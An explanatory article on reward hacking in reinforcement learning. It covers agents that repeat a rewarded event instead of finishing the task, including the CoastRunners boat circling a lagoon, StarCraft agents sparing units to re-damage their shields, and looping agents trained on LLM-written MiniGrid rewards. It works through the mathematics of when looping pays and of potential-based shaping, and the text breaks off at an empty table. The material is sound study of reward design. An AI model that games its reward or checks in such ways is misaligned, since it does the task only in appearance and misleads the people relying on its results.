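# Event-counting rewards and cycles of repeated credit in reinforcement learning

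## Rewards for events and agents that repeat them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually comes to favour the actions that bring a larger total. Whoever sets the task has to write a rule for giving reward, and a common rule gives a fixed amount each time a certain event happens, such as a target falling or a monster dying. This works as long as the event happens only on the way to finishing the task. If the agent can make the event happen again, it may get more reward by repeating it than by finishing.

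The standard example is CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats round a course. OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, made the example known. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. However, they score points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course.

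OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It kept turning in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

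That figure compares the agent with people who were presumably mostly trying to win a race, and the post gives no raw scores. More importantly, according to the post, the circling agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so it had no score-based reason to leave the lagoon.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, attribute the failure to the combination of the reward and the environment. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path may well be a sensible way to get it to follow the path if the items don't reappear. If they respawn, the agent can also earn reward by staying where they are. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon, but they report no run on an altered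 course.

### The boat race in the terms of the theory

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) recreated the CoastRunners problem on a small grid, as one of a suite of test environments from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The track is a square loop around a wall. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step, and gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise, the direction the arrow points. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much as going round the track.

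The **state**, written s, is everything about the game at one instant that affects what can happen next. In CoastRunners, it includes the boat's position, heading and speed, the positions of the other boats, which targets are standing, and how long until each fallen target returns. The timers are part of the state because two moments that are otherwise identical can lead to different futures if their timers differ.

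An **action** is what the agent does in a state, here a choice of steering and speed. A **transition** is the step from a state s, through an action, to a next state s′. The next state can depend partly on chance, since another boat can swerve. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. "Follow the course to the finish line" and "circle the lagoon" are both policies once someone specifies what to do at every position on the water.

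An **episode** is one run of the game, from a starting state to an end. A race ends when the boat crosses the finish line. If the boat never crosses it, the episode continues until a time limit, which Leike and colleagues set at 100 steps.

The **return** is the quantity the agent learns to make large. In the simplest case it is the sum of all rewards in the episode. More often the learner gives later rewards less weight, by means of a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1:

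G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003 percent. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end, as long as the individual rewards are bounded. The discount is often part of the learner, not the task. Leike and colleagues, for instance, define their environments without discounting but give their agents a γ of 0.99 because it helps training.

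An **optimal policy** is one whose expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. It is optimal for a given reward and a given γ, regardless of what the designer intended. OpenAI's post shows that circling the lagoon beat finishing the race in the normal way, so finishing normally was not optimal, but it does not show that circling was optimal either.

Leike and colleagues also score each agent on a performance function that it never observes, which measures how well it does what the designer intended. In the boat race, this function is the amount of clockwise motion minus the amount of anticlockwise motion, so stepping back and forth scores nothing. They trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the performance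 function in the environments where it differs from the reward. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has any way to detect the difference.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same boat race as a test bed and notes that an agent trained on the visible reward alone discovers the back-and-forth trick by itself. To get well-behaved starting agents, the researchers had to train them on the true return, which is normally hidden from the agent. They also had to choose γ carefully, setting it at 0.9. With a lower value, the agent gave no credit to the arrow tile several moves ahead and never learned to go round the track.

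### Four things a reward can pay for

A designer who wants the boat to race could reward crossing the finish line, time spent in some condition, hits, or the number of targets lying flat. These are different rules, even when the same English phrase can describe several of them, and the DeepMind suite contains an example of each.

A reward function can give points for **reaching a goal state**. Several of the grids have a goal cell worth 50 points. Entering it ends the episode, so the agent can collect those points only once per episode.

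A reward function can give reward for **being in a state**, at every step the agent spends there. The penalty of 1 point per time step is a negative reward of this type. The agent receives it in every state until the episode ends, which encourages it to finish sooner. A positive reward per step would encourage it to delay finishing. For example, a boat that earned a point for every step spent in first place would earn more by staying just ahead of its rivals and putting off the finish.

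A reward function can give a reward for **an event each time it occurs**, as with the 3 points for an arrow tile or the points for targets in CoastRunners. An event reward attaches to a transition, such as a target that was standing in s and is down in s′. The reward is the same no matter how often the event has happened before.

Finally, a reward can be based on **the size of a stock**, which is the number of things of a certain kind that exist in state s. This number is called the stock count, N(s). In the tomato-watering grid, the agent waters plants by walking onto them, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward at each step is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Walking onto a wet plant again adds nothing, because that plant is already counted. However, the agent can still get reward without watering the plants. One cell holds a bucket,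 and an agent that puts it over its head sees every tomato as watered, so it receives the full reward while the plants dry out.

A writer can switch between these meanings of "number of targets hit" without anybody noticing. Suppose the lagoon has three targets, ten steps apart on a thirty-step circle, and a fallen target stands up again after fifteen steps. The boat makes ten laps and hits every target on every lap. A second boat, for comparison, follows the course and hits twenty different targets once each, also ten steps apart and with the same delay.

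| What "number of targets hit" means | Ten laps of the lagoon | One run along the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, each time one occurs | 30 | 20 |
| Distinct targets hit at least once | 3 | 20 |
| Targets down at the moment of the last hit | 2 | 2 |
| Targets down, added up over every step until all are standing again | 450 | 300 |

A reward for every hit ranks the lagoon above the course, but a reward given only once for each distinct target ranks the course far above the lagoon. A reward given at the last hit for the number of targets down gives the two boats the same score, and fifteen steps later there would be no targets down to count. The reward in the last row is given for a stock at every step, as in the tomato grid. Here the stock is the number of targets down, and the lagoon ranks higher again because each new hit keeps a target down for another fifteen steps.

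The hits behave so differently from the stock because the stock count N(s) depends only on the state, while the running total of hits can't be determined from the state. If we ignore the other boats and any race clock, the lagoon boat ends its tenth lap in exactly the same state as its first, with the same position, heading and timers, and the same two targets down. A sequence of steps that returns the agent and its environment to an earlier state is a cycle. N(s) is therefore the same each time the cycle closes, but the total number of hits rises from 3 at the end of the first lap to 30 at the end of the tenth.

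### Why designers pay for steps along the way

An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal cannot collect reward for other events along the way. A chess program rewarded only for winning, for example, gains nothing by capturing pieces in a game it loses. However, a learner improves by comparing attempts that earned more reward with attempts that earned less, and when no attempt earns any reward, it has nothing to compare. Suppose that only one sequence of twenty moves leads to the goal and that the agent begins by choosing at random among four possible moves at each step. Its chance of finding the sequence in a given attempt is 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

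NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a full-scale example of the difficulty. To win, a player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, which the game generates anew each time, and carry it back to the surface. Players call this Ascension. A program can easily detect an Ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that agents achieve it so rarely that rewarding it alone gives them no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level.

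*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term reward shaping for rewards of this sort, which the agent receives on the way to a solution instead of only at the end. "Shaping" comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards rough approximations of a trick before the animal can perform it. In the simplest case, a base reward, R, defines the task and the designer adds a shaping reward, F, to speed up learning, so the agent receives R + F at each step. Real cases do not always divide so clearly. Krakovna and colleagues count the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also presents them as rewards for intermediate targets, but according to OpenAI the score was simply the reward that came with the game.

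Better algorithms have not removed the need for such help. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) examined tasks in which the agent must reach a subgoal that earns no reward, such as fetching a key to open the door to the prize. Deep-learning methods designed to work with subgoals failed to exploit this structure, and how well they learned depended heavily on how soon the reward followed the subgoal. When an agent gets stuck at that point, the obvious remedy is to reward the agent for fetching the key.

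The designer cannot easily tell the agent that the key is only a means to an end. The agent receives R + F as a single number, with nothing to mark how much of it is the task reward R and how much is the encouragement F. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels of the dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters there instead of pressing on towards the amulet.

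A second case in their collection comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, so they rewarded damage, measured as the loss of an enemy unit's hit points or shield points. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, recalls that the agents learned to leave alive a Protoss unit they could have destroyed, wait for its shields to recover, and then damage them again.

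## When a repeatable event pays more than the goal

The recharging shields in StarCraft and the returning targets in the lagoon both let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop, and the same three conditions make this possible. The event must be repeatable, as when a shield recovers or a fallen target stands up. The agent must lose less reward getting back into position than it gains from the event. Finally, earlier rewards must not reduce later ones, so that the tenth hit adds as much reward as the first.

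If any one of these conditions is missing, repeating the loop no longer increases total reward. The StarCraft agents would have gained nothing by sparing a damaged unit if its shields had not recovered, if waiting had lost them more reward than the extra damage earned, or if the reward function had credited each shield point only once.

### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a maze

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive to a particular place. At first, they gave it a reward for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. The agent ended up circling its starting point, 20 to 50 metres out. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to show that such loops are not just contrived examples.

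A rider circling far from the goal gets closer to it for about half of each lap and further away for the other half. The agent earned reward while approaching and lost none while moving away, so every lap added to its total reward without bringing the bicycle any nearer to the goal.

In Klassen's simplified version of the case, a bicycle stands on a row of places leading to a goal worth 100 points, and each step that doesn't reach the goal loses 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. Without discounting, repeating the pair enough times earns more than 100 points, or any other finite amount. The loop gains points because the 3-point bonus is larger than the 2 points lost on the two steps. With a bonus of 1.5, each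 pair would lose half a point and the agent would do better to ride to the goal.

The story has changed in retelling. In Parr (2024), *Shaping*, also lecture slides, the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent may go in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. That would be a different fault, because an agent that earns reward at every upright step only needs to keep the episode going, without returning to an earlier state.

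*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports the other classic case, a soccer robot, and also presents the best-known remedy for such loops. The designer wants the robot to score and adds a reward for getting the ball. Parr says that the robot "vibrates", continually touching the ball, and never tries to score. Touching the ball doesn't use it up, so the robot can earn the reward again by moving off the ball and back onto it, a cycle about as short as possible. A shot at goal would send the ball away and interrupt the touches.

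*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a language model wrote reward functions for MiniGrid, a suite of small grid-world puzzles. In the puzzle DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each reward function could store a small amount of data for the whole episode, so it could record that the agent had already received a bonus and withhold it the next time. One function kept no such record and added 0.02 points for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a large total reward but solving the puzzle in only about 5 percent of episodes, little better than the 2.3 percent average for agents with no added reward.

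Wang and colleagues tried to catch such failures automatically. After a short training run, a program raised a warning if the agent's average reward was above 0.5 while its success rate was below 20 percent. At 0.02 points per forward move, an agent reaches 0.5 in 25 moves. The language model then revised its reward function in response to the warning. After up to three rounds of this, agents on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 97.6 percent success. It is unclear from further tests in the paper how much of the gain came from the warnings and how much from a general list of mistakes to avoid.

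The warning also gave false alarms. On another puzzle, KeyCorridor, removing the warning raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent, though the reruns used only three random seeds. An agent that is still learning and one that is stuck in a loop can both have a high reward and a low success rate for a while. Telling them apart in advance requires calculating how much reward the loop yields.

### How much the goal must be worth

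Suppose an agent can go round a loop of k steps and earn a credit r on the last step of each lap. It can instead reach the goal in d steps, which earns a reward G and ends the episode. Neither route gives any other reward or penalty.

A reward on step n counts for γ^(n−1) times its face value. The agent that circles forever receives its credits on steps k, 2k, 3k and so on, so its return is

rγ^(k−1) + rγ^(2k−1) + rγ^(3k−1) + … = rγ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^k)

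This is a geometric series in which each term is γ^k times the one before. The agent that goes straight to the goal has a return of γ^(d−1)G. Circling wins if its return is the larger of the two, and dividing both by γ^(d−1) gives the condition

G < rγ^(k−d) / (1 − γ^k)

The same condition determines whether a single lap is better than going straight to the goal. An agent that does one lap and then heads for the goal has a return of rγ^(k−1) + γ^k·γ^(d−1)G, and comparing this with γ^(d−1)G gives the same inequality. After the lap, the agent is back in its starting state and faces the same choice. If one lap increases the return, so does the next, so the agent circles indefinitely.

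Take a loop of ten steps that earns 1 point per lap, and a goal fifty steps away.

| Discount factor γ | Return from circling forever | Present value of 1 goal point | Goal reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.0057 | 104 |
| 0.978 | 4.1 | 0.34 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.61 | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 0.95 | 105 |

Both low and high discount factors can make the agent prefer circling to reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth very little, but each point of the goal's reward is worth even less, because the goal lies forty steps beyond the first credit and loses about 98.5 percent of its value over those steps. At γ = 0.999, the goal keeps nearly all its value, but the credits for the laps lose value so slowly that the hundredth still counts for about 37 percent of its face value, and together they come to almost 100 points. If the goal were closer than the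 end of the first lap, only high discount factors would cause this problem.

The required goal reward is lowest when γ^k = 1 − k/d, which here means γ ≈ 0.978. If the goal is worth less than 12.2 points, the loop therefore has a higher return at every discount factor. This threshold is about 2.4 times what the agent would earn from the five laps it could complete in the time it takes to reach the goal. As the goal gets further away relative to the length of the lap, that multiple rises towards e, or about 2.7.

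Setting G very high doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the designer often doesn't know d, the time the best route takes. If the designer knew the best route, there would be less need to train an agent. An agent that has never reached the goal also has no estimate of G, however large G is, but it may already have received the credit many times.

When the agent earns the credit at every step, including the steps on the way to the goal, the distance d no longer matters. Both routes earn the same credits until the agent is next to the goal, where it can take G or carry on collecting. Carrying on is worth r/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so an agent that could walk forward forever at 0.02 points a move would have a return of 2 points. The agent earns nothing while it turns corners, so one that spent a third of its steps turning would get about 1.3. A goal would have to be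 worth more than that for the agent to take it, even from the neighbouring cell.

### Deadlines, averages and fresh starts

Many training runs end each episode after a fixed number of steps, H, often without discounting. This deadline does not remove the incentive to loop. If the agent knows the deadline, its best plan is usually to keep looping and reach the goal just before time runs out.

Suppose the loop and goal are the same, but the deadline is 200 steps and the goal reward is 10 points. Going straight to the goal earns 10 points, and circling until time runs out earns 20. But an agent that circles for 150 steps and spends the last 50 going to the goal earns 25 points, 15 from its laps and 10 from the goal. It would skip the goal only if the goal reward were less than 5 points, which is what it could earn by circling during those last 50 steps.

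A deadline makes it fairly easy to get the agent to finish, but very hard to get it to finish promptly. In a predictable environment with no discounting, laps before the trip add reward without reducing the goal's reward, so raising G from 10 to 10,000 would not make the agent finish any earlier. A discount factor below 1 would give it a reason to leave earlier, because each lap delays the goal by k steps. A risk of something going wrong on the way would also give it a reason to leave earlier.

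All of this assumes that the state includes the time remaining. Without that information, the agent can't tell the first lap from the last lap that leaves time to finish, so it may circle until the episode ends.

Some learning algorithms maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run instead of a discounted sum. A goal that the agent can reach only once then adds nothing to the average, because its reward G divided by an ever larger number of steps shrinks to zero. In an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, the agent does best by finding the cycle with the highest average reward per step and staying on it. This is because any long sequence of steps can be split into cycles and a leftover path that never visits the same state twice. The leftover path has fewer steps than there are states, so its effect on the average disappears as the sequence grows, and no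 mixture of cycles can have a higher average than the best one.

The length of the lap therefore matters as much as the credit. A three-step lap worth 1 point earns more per step than a ten-step lap worth 3, and the soccer robot's tiny lap could likewise beat a long passing move with a larger reward.

If the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and carries on, finishing also becomes a cycle, which earns G every d steps. On average reward, the loop is then better only if r/k is greater than G/d, so in the example the goal needs to be worth just 5 points. With discounting, restarting multiplies the required goal reward by (1 − γ^d). This helps most when the loop's advantage comes from adding up endless laps, so the requirement falls from 105 points to 5.1 at γ = 0.999, and from 15.6 to 6.2 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 it falls only from 104 to 103, because the goal is so distant that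 discounting leaves the first arrival worth little and the second almost nothing.

### Loops made by praise

People who train an agent by approving of some actions and disapproving of others can create a loop without writing a reward function. Knox and Stone (2012) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In their system, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program called TAMER learns to predict what the trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent uses these predictions as its reward.

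Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained agents, 27 on the video game Tetris and 19 on the mountain car task. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

Knox and Stone reasoned that when a trainer gives so much praise, some route probably brings the agent back to where it was with a net gain. They call this the positive circuits problem. At γ = 1 such a circuit has an infinite return, so an optimal agent never reaches the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. Below 1 the return is finite but can still exceed the trainer's reward along the way to the goal. For example, if the circuit averages 0.5 points a step and γ is 0.99, the formula r/(1 − γ) gives a return of about 50 points, and the route to the goal may well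 earn less.

Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, in which a car must drive back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. They fixed the reward predictions learned from the 19 trainers and trained new agents on them at fifteen discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the final 500 episodes with any of the 19 sets of predictions. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19.

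The agents did learn, since with all 19 trainers the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent at γ = 0. The agents at γ = 1 typically did well at first and then collapsed quickly, as if they had discovered the circuit partway through training. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each drove round in a repeating pattern until the episode ended.

However, these trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which consider only the immediate reward. People may praise differently when the learner looks ahead. In the second experiment, therefore, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live at one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1). The agent had to reach a goal cell in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or after 300 steps.

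Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but with only 7 to 10 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The trainers adapted somewhat. Those working with higher discount factors used more punishment, and one in the γ = 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. The added punishment was seldom enough to remove the loops. When Knox and Stone examined the reward predictions after training, 35 of the 42 sets contained at least one loop with a net gain. The seven without one all came from groups with γ of 0.7 or more, so every trainer in the γ = 0 group had created a loop. These loops did not harm the γ = 0 agents, because they considered only the next reward and not the total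 gain from going around a loop.

Knox and Stone's results favour the lowest discount factors, whereas in the table above 0.9 was about as bad as 0.999. The results differ because the rewards are in different places. In the table, the agent's only reason to head for the goal is a prize fifty steps away, which counts for little under a low discount factor. A human trainer rewards correct moves all along the route, so an agent with γ = 0 can follow the praise from one move to the next and reach the goal without giving it any weight. The disadvantage, as Knox and Stone point out, is that the trainer can then teach the agent how to behave but not what to aim for. If someone blocks the usual path, the agent can't work out another route because it has no distant reward to guide it.

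Knox and Stone (2014) therefore looked for a way to let the agent plan ahead safely. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, they made the task continuous, so the agent could keep receiving reward after reaching the goal. In simple tasks this reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, as the restart calculation would suggest for high discount factors. People could then train agents that looked well ahead, provided the algorithm updated its estimates for all states evenly. When the algorithm updated states near the agent more often than others, as a learner in a large environment might have to, generous praise caused problems again.

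Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give reason to doubt that people simply praise too much. They asked whether people use rewards as incentives for a learner to collect or as signals that a move was right. A signal can work even if it creates a loop. But if people meant their rewards as incentives, they should avoid loops, or at least remove them once a learner exploits them.

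In the first experiment, 39 participants trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog was supposed to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right corner and keep out of a flower garden. Each participant saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, that covered every possible step on the grid. They responded to each move on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues also asked which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would like, and 32 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises to nothing.

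This allowed Ho and colleagues to count loops that would be attractive by the participant's own standards. Of the 39 participants, 36 had created at least one. The responses to a six-step lap that followed the path most of the way and came back through the garden added up to +1.20 on average. Participants generally punished the dog for entering the garden, but they rewarded it for the steps along the path and again for leaving the garden. With γ = 0.99, the responses of 38 of the 39 participants would have led a reward-maximising dog into a loop.

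Yet these people's rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly over all the moves, with an average of −0.03. Knox and Stone had similarly found that half of the trainers who mostly punished also created circuits. A balanced average can't rule out a loop, because an agent can choose the moves that earn reward and avoid most of the others. To prevent a loop, the punishment has to fall on the way back and be large enough to cancel the gain.

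The participants penalized the dog too little for going back, in two different ways. One group of 15 responded to whether each move was correct, so a dog could stray, receive reward for correcting itself, and stray again. Another group of 16 responded mainly to the kind of tile the dog stepped on. They rewarded it for stepping on the path in either direction, so it could earn reward by walking back and forth.

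Those judgments concerned isolated moves, and a teacher with a single pupil might become stricter over time. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog programmed to improve regardless of feedback, which then walked the six-step lap. In one experiment, the lap still earned an average of +0.67 after two days of perfect performance. In a longer one, it earned +0.19 after seven perfect days, which was not reliably different from zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path had shrunk but not disappeared. Participants may have been phasing out praise that no longer seemed necessary, which would lower the lap's total reward even if they weren't trying to remove the incentive to repeat it.

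The most direct test used dogs that learned from participants' feedback. In each of three versions, 180 participants each trained a dog running one of six learning algorithms for ten game days. A day ended after ten steps or when the dog reached the house. Four algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which moves the teacher considered correct. Participants taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the second kind to enter the house. The reward-maximising dogs tended to stay on the path and collect rewards. In the first two versions, participants showed no sign of cutting the rewards along the path when a dog exploited them, and in the first they gave slightly more to the algorithms that could plan ahead. The results were similar when the learner looked like a child instead of a dog.

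The ten-step limit did not remove the incentive either. The direct route took four steps, so a dog that knew the limit could have walked the six-step lap and still reached the house in time.

The reward-maximising algorithms were capable of learning the task. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers, including one that gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path, no reward for the steps in between, and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards along the path. All six algorithms eventually learned the route from that teacher.

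## Why potential-based shaping removes the profit from cycles

The bicycle and the cartoon dogs could profit from a loop because they gained more reward by moving forward than they lost by moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a shaping reward that takes back exactly as much as it has given. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. It is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns

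F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the base reward R, where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with.

They prove that if F has this form, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R, a property called policy invariance. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, and it needs no other condition when γ is below 1 and the run never ends. For γ = 1, Klassen lists two further conditions. There must be a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must reach it with probability 1. A grid in which one move in five goes in a random direction meets the second condition, because even a policy that tries to avoid the goal eventually reaches it. The simplified bicycle example doesn't meet this condition, because the rider can go back and forth forever, but it still shows how the remedy works.

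According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus had established a similar result in operations research in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

The theorem shows that R and R + F have the same optimal policies, so shaping cannot repair a faulty base reward. If R contains a profitable cycle, that cycle is just as profitable under R + F. In CoastRunners, the points for hitting targets were the base reward, so adding a potential would not have given the agent a reason to leave the lagoon.

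### Charging the bicycle for going back

Without discounting, the shaping reward for a step is simply the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Around a loop that goes from s₁ to s₂, then s₃, and back to s₁, the agent earns

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

In a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping reward leaves the loop's total reward unchanged. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), this was the original motivation for the method. The loop's length is also unchanged, so agents maximising average reward per step still prefer the same loops.

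In the simplified bicycle example, Klassen replaces the 3-point bonus for forward steps with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places along the row, and 9 for the goal. A step forward still gains 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, the usual 1 plus the 3 that the agent received for going forward. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any shaping.

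| Route from the first place to the goal | Base reward | With 3 points per forward step | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| With one extra step back and forward | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| With ten extra steps back and forward | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The rider earns more by wasting time under the one-sided bonus. Potentials instead add exactly 9 points to each route's base reward, because the potential rises by 9 from the start to the goal. All the routes end at the goal, so these points don't change which route is best.

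On open ground, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would also make circling unprofitable, because on each lap the rider would lose as much shaping reward moving away from the goal as it gained moving toward it.

Parr introduces the method by requiring the shaping reward to add up to zero around every loop. Without discounting, this requirement leads to potentials if the agent can get from any state to any other. We can choose a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total shaping reward along any route from there to s. Every route gives the same total, because adding the same return path to each one makes a loop that adds up to zero. The shaping reward for a step is then the potential of the state where it ends minus the potential of the state where it starts.

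*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the physical analogy suggested by the word "potential". The energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the start and end points, not on the path between them. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height, however many hills were on the way.

### The discounted case

When γ is below 1, a loop's shaping rewards no longer have to add up to zero. We can still work out their total along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With the discounting included, it is

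[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the path. Only the two ends remain:

γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, and the formula for F multiplies Φ(s′) by γ so that the terms cancel. The agent receives credit for a state when it arrives and loses that credit when it leaves, one step later. Discounting multiplies the later loss by γ, so the credit on arrival must be multiplied by γ too.

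If the run never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero, and so does γ^TΦ(s_T) as long as the potentials are bounded, which they always are when there are finitely many states. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy starting from s₀, whether it goes to the goal, circles forever or wanders at random. This total is the same in every individual run, not only on average.

### The effect on each action

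The telescoping sum compares whole runs. A second proof, which Klassen also presents, compares the actions available in a single state. It uses the **Q-value**, Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards.

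Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The last Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. If we write Q′(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q′(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + F(s,s′) + γ max Q′(s′,a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with reward R + F. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q′ gives the Q-values of the shaped task. When γ = 1, the final state's potential should be zero for the formula to hold.

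Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it can't change which action is best. In the second place on the bicycle row, for example, a step forward is worth 98 points in the base task and a step back is worth 96. With shaping, they are worth 104 and 102. Both values rise by 6, which equals −Φ(s) when the goal has potential zero. Subtracting 9 from all the potentials sets the goal's potential to zero and the second place's to −6, and leaves the differences between potentials unchanged.

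The same shift applies to every policy, including bad ones. The *Reward Shaping* notes prove this for runs of fixed length by working backwards from the last step. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best return under R therefore falls 5 points short under R + F. This is useful because a learner often stops before it finds an optimal policy, and shaping doesn't make a mediocre policy look any closer to the best one.

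Shaping preserves all these differences, but it can still help an agent learn by giving it information sooner. Suppose Φ(s) is exactly the best return available from s in the base task. Every optimal action then has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead instead of waiting for a distant goal. A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid in which each step loses 1 point and 80 percent of moves go as intended, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

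### A lap can earn shaping reward

That potential is negative everywhere except at the goal. Without discounting, potential-based shaping never gives the agent a net benefit from a cycle, but it can when γ is below 1 and the potential is negative. Explanations of the theorem often miss this. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, writes that the agent never gets a net benefit from a cycle.

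Take a lap of k steps that starts and ends in state s. By the telescoping formula, its shaping rewards add up to

γ^kΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s)

The discounted shaping reward for a k-step lap that starts and ends at s is (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. With Φ(s) = −10, γ = 0.99 and k = 10, one lap earns about 0.96 points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects the claim that cycles generate no shaping reward, on the grounds that individual steps within them can earn some. In this example, the whole lap earns some too.

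Suppose the goal has a potential of zero and the agent can do any number of laps before going there. The laps are harmless because the agent would collect the same total shaping reward by going straight to the goal.

| What the agent does | Shaping reward from laps | Shaping reward from the trip to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
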